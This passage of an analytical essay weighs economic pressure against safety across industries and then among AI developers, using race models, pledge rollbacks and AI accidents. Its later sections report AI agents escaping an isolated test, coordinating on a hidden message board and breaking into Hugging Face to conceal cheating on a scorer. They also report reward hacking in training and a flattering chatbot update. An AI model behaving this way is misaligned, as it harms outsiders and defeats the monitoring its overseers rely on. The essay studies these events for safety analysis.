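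Suppose a worn pump has a 20% chance of causing a 30-day shutdown and would cost $1 million to replace. The shutdown would cost the owner $13.5 million, so the expected loss is $2.7 million, and the owner will buy the new pump even if it ignores the risk to neighbours. A price-regulated utility that could charge its customers for 80% of the loss would expect to lose only $540,000, and might leave the old pump in place. But it might also be able to charge them for the new pump. Hausman accepts that theory alone can't settle which kind of owner will be more careful.

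This incentive works only for safety measures that also prevent shutdowns. A higher sea wall that might be needed once in 10,000 years does nothing to keep a reactor running in an ordinary year. American law also limits what an owner must pay for a nuclear disaster. When Hausman wrote, each owner carried $375 million of insurance and could owe about $112 million more per reactor toward a shared fund. The government was responsible for everything above that. The owner would also lose the reactor, but a meltdown could do far more harm than all of this combined.

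In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, a dangerous reactor could keep earning money. She also thinks the result might not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has little future revenue to protect.

Two other points weaken Hausman's evidence. Most of the utilities that gave up reactors were already investor-owned, so the study tests what happens when profit-seeking owners have to pay for their own shutdowns, not what happens when a profit motive first appears. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) also corrected several problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned shutdowns, and found a much smaller improvement that was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. It did not re-examine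 fires or radiation. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the transfers did not noticeably harm safety, but it is doubtful that they improved it much.

### Two kinds of private owner

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 244 buyouts of publicly traded American companies and found that injuries per worker fell by 11 to 15% compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injuries were still lower four years after the buyouts. This contrasts with the firms' reputation for ruthless cost-cutting and with the research on debt, which suggests that injuries should rise after a buyout.

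At least some of the drop in reported injuries after buyouts was probably real, and not just underreporting by the new owners, because government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information about operations and monitored them more closely. But buyers may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway, and a comparison with similar workplaces can't rule that out.

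Debt still seems to have done some harm, because injuries fell less when the buyers had borrowed more. Injuries fell most at companies that had probably been under pressure for quick results, such as those whose big shareholders bought and sold shares frequently. Cohn and colleagues call the link between this pressure and injuries speculative, but it fits with the injuries at companies that barely met their forecasts.

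In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied records for 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed from private owners to companies listed on the stock market. They compared each of those mines before and after the change. Under listed owners, coal output per hour of work rose by 13%, and inspectors found 57% more violations that they thought unlikely to cause an accident. There was no clear increase in violations that inspectors thought very likely to cause one.

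Deaths still rose by about 0.1 a year per mine, about five times the average of 0.02. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because deaths at any one mine are so rare. The result held when Gilje and Wittry counted only accidents that killed a single miner, so it doesn't depend on a few disasters.

The higher output was worth an estimated $3.2 million a year to an average mine. If all of it came from taking more risks, the owners gained about $33 million for each extra death. That is well above the value American regulators normally put on a life, so an economist might not call it underspending on safety. However, the calculation leaves out injuries, and the miners might disagree with that judgment.

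The changes appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders can't easily tell whether poor profits come from low prices or bad managers, so managers take risks to keep profits up. A family that owns a private mine knows why profits are poor, and may also live among the miners.

When the safety agency closed or moved an office, leaving its inspectors much farther away, violations and output both rose at the listed companies' mines. Privately held mines did not change in this way. This supports Hausman's warning that the behavior of profit-seeking owners depends heavily on the regulator.

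Private equity firms want profit as much as listed mining companies do, yet injuries fell under private equity and deaths rose under the listed companies. So the desire for profit can't by itself explain how dangerous a firm is. How soon managers must show results and how much the owners know about the work seem to matter more.

### Did privatisation make British trains less safe?

From 1994 the British government split the state railway, British Rail, into about 100 organisations and sold them. Many people feared that safety would suffer, partly because one company would look after the track while others ran the trains.

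Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined nearly all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Because accidents per kilometre travelled had already been falling for decades under British Rail, Evans projected that trend forward and compared the privatised railway with the projection. The privatised railway had fewer accidents of every kind than projected. More people than projected died in collisions and derailments, but only because one crash, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, was so severe.

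In BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), Evans estimated that about 150 people were alive who would have died if the old trend had continued. The railway writer Christian Wolmar objected that nobody can know what the trend would have been, because British Rail might have improved faster as technology got better and the public demanded more spending on safety.

This is a reasonable objection, because small differences in the trend compound over time. In a later paper, Evans estimated the long-term fall in train collisions and derailments at 7.4% a year. At that rate, accidents drop to 46% of their starting level in ten years. If British Rail could have managed 10% a year, accidents would have dropped to 35%, a much harder standard for the privatised railway to meet.

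Wolmar also blamed privatisation for the derailment at Hatfield in 2000, where a rail that should have been repaired broke. The track owner and its maintenance contractor had failed to communicate properly. Evans thought it plausible that some crashes would not have happened under British Rail, but argued that privatisation had prevented others. He may well be right about both. If so, listing only the crashes that privatisation caused would misrepresent its overall effect.

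The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) reviews similar changes in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and Europe, and finds no evidence that they made railways less safe. Evans, who also wrote this report, notes that there were few studies to review. Governments had also generally spent more on safety regulation when they reorganised their railways, so we can't infer from these results what would happen if a government sold its railway and left safety unregulated.

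### Can injury counts tell us about disasters?

Most of this research covers sprains, cuts and broken bones, or small faults at power plants. People ask about economic pressure because of explosions, crashes and leaks that kill many people at once, but these are usually too rare to study statistically.

Suppose that each year a careful chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and a careless one has twice that. A researcher following 100 plants of each kind for ten years should expect one disaster among the careful plants and two among the careless ones. But about 39% of the time, the careful plants would have at least as many disasters as the careless ones by luck. Even with 30 years of records, Rose could not estimate the effect on fatal crashes precisely, because the average airline in her sample had only one every six years.

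Counting smaller events gets around this problem only if they rise and fall with the risk of disaster, and at BP they did not. A company short of cash could put off replacing pipes for years without hurting anyone, and a study of injuries would miss the danger. Such a study could also overstate the risk of disaster, since rushed workers may fall off ladders more often even in a factory where nothing can explode.

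Reports of minor events also depend on how honest people are, so Evans left them out of his review and used only accidents. Hausman's measures are better than most, because a plant can hardly hide an unplanned shutdown from the electricity grid. But she says that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that she has to presume it rises and falls with the events she counted.

The coal study comes closest to the question, as it counts deaths and separates unlikely accidents from likely ones. The listed companies in it took more of the risks that rarely lead to an accident, which a manager can hope to get away with. Boomhower's finding that oil-well blowouts fell after Texas required bonds is also about sudden accidents, though the fall can't be tied to particular firms. The studies are fairly strong evidence that financial pressure increases ordinary injuries, by perhaps 5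 to 15%. The effect on disasters could be much larger or smaller, and there is too little evidence to say which.

### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Like Challenger, the two Soviet disasters that Hendrycks and colleagues cite in *Organizational Risks* happened in state programmes.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The reactor's power had fallen so low that the reactor was unstable. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 people died within months, and radioactive dust spread across Europe.

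Much of the fault lay in the design. In most Western reactors the nuclear reaction slows down if the cooling water boils away, but in the type used at Chernobyl it sped up. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, had graphite tips that briefly increased it at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Soviet specialists had noticed this at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983. The designers proposed to limit how far operators could pull the rods out, which would have cost little, but never did. Because officials treated reactor faults as secrets, the operators at Chernobyl did not know that the shutdown button could set off a surge.

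There was production pressure too. The turbine test should have been finished before the reactor entered service, but managers accepted the reactor at the end of 1983, in time for that year's plan. On the day before the accident, the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep supplying electricity. This delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it.

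Chernobyl shows that disasters can happen without a profit motive or a commercial rival. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that economic pressure causes accidents, because a production plan can rush people just as a sales target can. Still, the pressure mainly explains why the test happened late at night with the wrong crew. The failure to deal with the control rods looks more like bad organisation and secrecy than an attempt to save money.

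The accident at Sverdlovsk is harder to explain by economics. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city and killed at least 66 people. *Organizational Risks* attributes the release to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe, nobody recorded this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without it. Alibek was not there, but if his account is right, the immediate cause was the failure to record that the filter had been removed.

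Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. An international treaty had banned such weapons, so officials could not warn people living downwind without revealing the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Secrecy protected these officials much as bankruptcy protects the owners of a small oil company. The people in danger could not sue, complain to a newspaper or vote anyone out, so the officials had little reason to keep them safe. It therefore seems fair to extend the cost-shifting claim to the officials. But the remedies economists usually propose, such as fines and compulsory insurance, would have little effect on a state that can excuse itself from paying.

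The claim also becomes much harder to test if any plan, deadline or secret counts as economic pressure, because hardly any accident could then count against it. A proper test would compare Soviet plants under tight production plans with plants under looser ones. That would require reliable accident records, and the officials who kept them had good reason to leave things out.

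## Do AI developers have an incentive to cut corners?

Unlike the operators at Chernobyl, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have commercial rivals. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, competes with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and with Google DeepMind, Meta and others. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. The leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment. Rose compared airlines' finances with their accident records, but nobody can yet do the same for AI developers, so the evidence comes mostly from theories of competition and from what the companies have done.

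### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, but each team chooses its own safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

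A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In this model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is 1, the largest possible difference in capability helps a team as much as abandoning all precautions. If μ is 5, it helps five times as much, so a team gains relatively little by abandoning precautions.

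Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

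εse/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

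| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest when the teams know least about who is ahead. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.1, and enmity is 1, so a team gains nothing if a rival wins. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.4, which would give it nearly a 40% chance of success. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.1, where the runner-up can no longer undercut it, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

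Close rivals are therefore dangerous, and American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which expresses high enmity in the model's terms.

Adding more teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

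Developers in this model skimp on safety because they would otherwise probably lose to a rival, even though a winner whose AI fails loses everything it hoped to gain. None of them shifts losses onto outsiders, so competition could make AI developers careless even if they had to bear all the losses from a disaster themselves. A heavy enough penalty would still restrain them.

The model assumes that the race has a single finish line, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no customer, regulator or court reacts to anything the teams do. These are strong assumptions. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still sell a great deal. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell. The percentages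 are therefore no use as forecasts, but the model explains how teams that all fear a disaster could still make one likely.

### When competition leaves safety alone

Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't normally skip safety tests to get there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. Regulators would not let a company sell a drug if it had skipped the trials, so it would gain nothing by finishing early.

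Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI developers face weaker pressure to make their products safe, because customers can't inspect a model for safety and regulators find safety hard to measure. They added that developers can move to another country if they dislike the rules where they are.

AI companies may not be in a race at all. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries this has been worth more than being first. If the same is true of AI, developers have little reason to give up safety for speed.

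Even in a race, companies may choose to be careful if the payoffs are right. Suppose two companies each decide whether to develop AI carefully, and one of them expects these (invented) profits:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 4 |

The company earns 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both are careless and earn 4 each, though each could have earned 10 if both had been careful.

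Now suppose customers and regulators punish carelessness, so that undercutting a careful rival earns only 8. The company then expects to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If being the only careful company also earned 3 instead of 2, a likelihood of just over one in three would be enough.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to be careful. Four correspond to numbers in the table: companies gain more when everyone is careful (the 10), lose less by being careful alone (the 2), gain less by undercutting others (the 12), and do worse when everyone is careless (the 4). The fifth is trust that rivals will be careful.

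An industry can sometimes create these conditions for itself. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants, and observers generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can back the institute with penalties. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to help it instead, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first.

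### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race to develop AI. They recruited people online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

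However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply the following earnings for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings each if both are always safe | Expected earnings each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices players actually made, from round two |
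|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even though two players who always chose it could expect to lose nearly everything. The option was tempting because a player facing an always-safe opponent could win the whole prize by choosing it in just one of nine rounds. Doing so carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

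Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy an opponent's recklessness. When a player had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching to the unsafe one were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

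The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has weaker support. When both players had just made safe choices, the leading player tended to choose safely again, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much more careful people would have been without one. The stakes were also tiny, and players could harm only their own earnings. The results make it more believable that people will take risks in a race even when both sides would do better by being careful, but we can't infer from them how often a company with lawyers, customers and a safety team would do the same.

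### Who gets hurt when an AI system fails?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that an unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its failures mainly hurt people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Plane crashes mainly hurt people who fly, and they would stop flying if the danger outweighed the benefits. If they keep flying, they are on average better off despite the crashes.

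Garfinkel expects even this kind of harm to shrink over time, because people are less willing to use a technology the more unsafe it is, and everybody has some reason to fix it. The exception would be a failure so severe that nobody has a chance to fix the technology afterward.

The argument about users assumes that they know the risk, which the Comet's passengers and the Pinto's buyers did not. People may also accept a dangerous technology to gain an advantage over a rival. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air despite the risk of crashes, and one crashed in Greenland in 1968. Garfinkel accepts that this can happen, but thinks it requires an unusual combination of conditions: the technology must offer its users large benefits at little risk to themselves, put outsiders in serious danger, and become safer only slowly.

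AI developers have a good commercial reason to prevent harm to their customers, but many uses of AI can also harm other people. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files will soon lose that customer. Customers have much less reason to leave if an AI system harms a stranger, as when OpenAI's models broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If a chatbot helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, that would not drive the terrorist away. Developers also use their newest models themselves, so even before selling a system, they can gain from it while it puts outsiders at risk.

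Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, but thought users and the public were most exposed to them. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states will lead to a catastrophe within five years if no one takes extra precautions. This figure is an average of opinions, and the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes a million deaths, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, about one and a half times the $65 billion that the Gulf oil spill cost BP.

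### Have developers cut corners?

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reports an estimate that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, made the estimate at the columnist's request after the companies declined to give figures. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, but probably missed some staff whose work isn't visible online.

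OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic objected that safety is part of every key team's work, so a count of specialists leaves out many people who reduce risks.

Even an exact count of safety staff would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many are enough. The training cuts at BP's Texas City refinery were revealing because the department shrank sharply while managers were under orders to save money. For the same reason, a change over time at OpenAI is more informative than the figure of 373. In 2023 the company announced a new safety team and promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team, and both of the team's leaders had left.

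The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds. Some had made the promise depend on what their competitors do.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. The institute also funded Han's research on AI races. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. These are reasons for caution about the grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+. The weakened promises are better evidence because they don't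 depend on the reviewers' opinion of a company.

The theory of races predicts that a company will be careful only if its rivals are. Such a company might still be acting in good faith. It could sincerely believe that pausing alone would increase the danger, because a careless rival might then win the race. But every company in the race can make this argument, including the careless ones.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies could become unsafe without anyone choosing to cut corners. They identify four conditions behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and think all four are present in AI development:

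- Pressure to release new models leaves people who urge caution to prove that a model is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- Each model that causes no catastrophe makes the next one seem safer than it is.
- Warnings from safety researchers may never reach the people who decide on releases.
- Developers write and enforce most of their own safety rules, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the FAA.

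According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

However, Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy. They chose three disasters because they were well documented, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often these conditions end in failure. They also have no records comparable to the NASA files that Vaughan used to follow engineers' reasoning from one flight to the next.

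The closest parallel to NASA's conduct is probably how AI developers have handled their promises to pause. They named conditions under which they would stop, then loosened those conditions as their systems grew more capable, much as Lawrence Mulloy kept waiving his own constraint on shuttle launches. But NASA's engineers could measure the burns on an O-ring, while some of the AI companies' thresholds aren't numerical, so it is harder to tell when a developer has reached one.

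### Have they slowed down?

Developers have sometimes delayed a model because of safety concerns. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 when its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He nevertheless ordered more tests. After nearly a week, they showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

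OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Boeing, by contrast, kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash while it worked on new software.

OpenAI's decision to halt came two months after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Google, Meta and Anthropic had since reported similar incidents, and another one would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI. It may therefore have acted as much to protect its reputation as out of concern for others, but either motive would make it more careful.

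The largest delay so far is Anthropic's. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and bring the model's behaviour closer to what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. As WPXI reports, the evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company loses more progress in a six-week delay now than it would have in 2025.

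Even if the delay sets Anthropic back, it may do little to slow AI as a whole, because rivals can keep training in the meantime.

It isn't clear how large the sacrifice was. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. They may have thought customers would value a safer model, or that six weeks was too short to matter.

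In the same announcement, Amodei called for laws barring any developer from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had kept pace. Such laws might suit a company that is already ahead, but a company would also want them if it preferred to be careful and could not trust its rivals to do the same.

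## What caused the AI accidents that have already happened?

A developer's promises and pauses show what it says it will give up for safety, but they can't explain a particular accident. A few AI accidents have left enough evidence to apply the same four tests as for Bhopal or the 737 MAX, which cover what the hazard was, what the remedy was, why it was declined and who expected to pay.

### A reversed sign

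In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training pushed the model toward text that people would rate worst. As *Organizational Risks* recounts, the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training overnight.

Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues, who ran the experiment, wrote in their paper that they had been asleep. Such a mistake normally produces gibberish, but by chance the same bug left the model fluent. The people rating the text could not stop the training, so the researchers suggested giving them a way to do it, like the cord that Toyota factory workers pull to halt the production line.

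This was an engineering failure. Nobody knew about the bug, so nobody could have left it in to save money. Leaving the training to run while the researchers slept saved the cost of a night shift, but the experiment could hardly hurt anyone, so paying someone to watch it would have been poor value. A definition of economic pressure that included this decision would include nearly everything.

### The Uber test car

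On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

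The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, because engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down at a phone.

These were design errors, but Uber had also disabled a working safeguard, the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

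Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. A second person might have noticed that the first was looking at a phone, though the company said the second person had been there to record data, not for safety. Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller warned colleagues that the cars were having too many accidents and asked for two people in each car again and far fewer cars on the road.

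So someone at Uber knew of the danger, and the remedies were cheap. It is harder to show that Uber declined them to save money or time. Taking one person out of each car saves wages, and Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, Google's sister company. But the NTSB did not list cost or competition among the causes. It blamed the operator's distraction first, and then Uber's failure to assess risks and supervise its operators adequately, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager at the time.

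Poor organisation explains this accident best, and economic pressure probably contributed. The woman who died had not agreed to take part in the test, but there is no sign that Uber took less care because a stranger would bear the loss. Uber settled with her family within two weeks and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users far too readily. It praised their bad ideas, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

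OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts on its website. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company's release tests did not measure it. The tests it did run had good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

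The testers' vague sense that something was off was a much weaker warning than those at Texas City, and OpenAI may sincerely have trusted its figures more. But looking into the testers' doubts would have taken only a few days. The figures it trusted were also partly commercial. The New York Times later reported that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

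This case is best described as a misjudgment that commercial incentives made easier, rather than as cutting corners, because OpenAI was not mainly trying to save money. It trained the model to please customers and then judged it by whether they were pleased. Makers of chainsaws or aircraft can expect to lose customers if their products are dangerous, but a flattering chatbot may harm people in a way that makes them use it more, so customers' approval is a poor guide to its safety.

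Results from later models suggest that developers can do a lot about the problem. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports a study by the evaluation lab Transluce, which simulated conversations with users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of the conversations, and the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. The GPT-4o figure is not specific to the version OpenAI withdrew, and the study doesn't show that OpenAI could have done as well in 2025.

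### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of these cases for the AI industry is also the hardest to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and was running them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took login credentials and four private collections of code.

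At OpenAI's request, the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research studied the agents' actions. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already answer the test without solving its problems properly. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could hide this cheating, although Platformer points out that the scorer never checked for it.

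In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No recorded response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
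| 4–6 July | A shared service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed the tests |
| 19 July | Another alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | Stopped the test |

When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI may also have missed an earlier attack. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* says outside researchers later found evidence that the company's agents had attacked a popular software service in May.

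The repeated warnings resemble the burned O-rings before Challenger, but NASA's engineers knew about the earlier burns and had persuaded themselves that the joint could withstand them. At OpenAI, different people seem to have seen different parts of the problem. The team that noticed the message board in May may never have spoken to the staff on call in June. If so, this was closer to the Zeebrugge ferry, where nobody could see how much the others had reduced the safety margin.

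### Could more time or money have prevented it?

The engineering explanation starts with how OpenAI trained the models. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results, and a model can earn the reward in ways nobody intended. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the full reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during training that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack.

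The test made matters worse because some of its problems may have been impossible. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI gave them longer to work on a problem.

Developers have known about this kind of cheating for at least ten years and still can't reliably prevent it. In May 2026, METR published 44 cases in which agents from the major developers had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its studies tried to cheat at least some of the time. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic working on this problem, wrote that no lab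 has a robust solution. OpenAI therefore could not have obtained a well-behaved model by spending more money.

OpenAI could have spent more on confining and monitoring the models it had. It needed a barrier that would hold even if its models misbehaved, or staff who would notice in time. The Therac-20 radiation machine had such a barrier in its separate hardware, which made up for its faulty software.

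OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read the written reasoning of agents that helped its programmers, but it had mostly not used them in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which may be why the company had not used it everywhere.

This is good evidence that an affordable remedy existed, though OpenAI made the claim after the accident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the test continued even though the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source.

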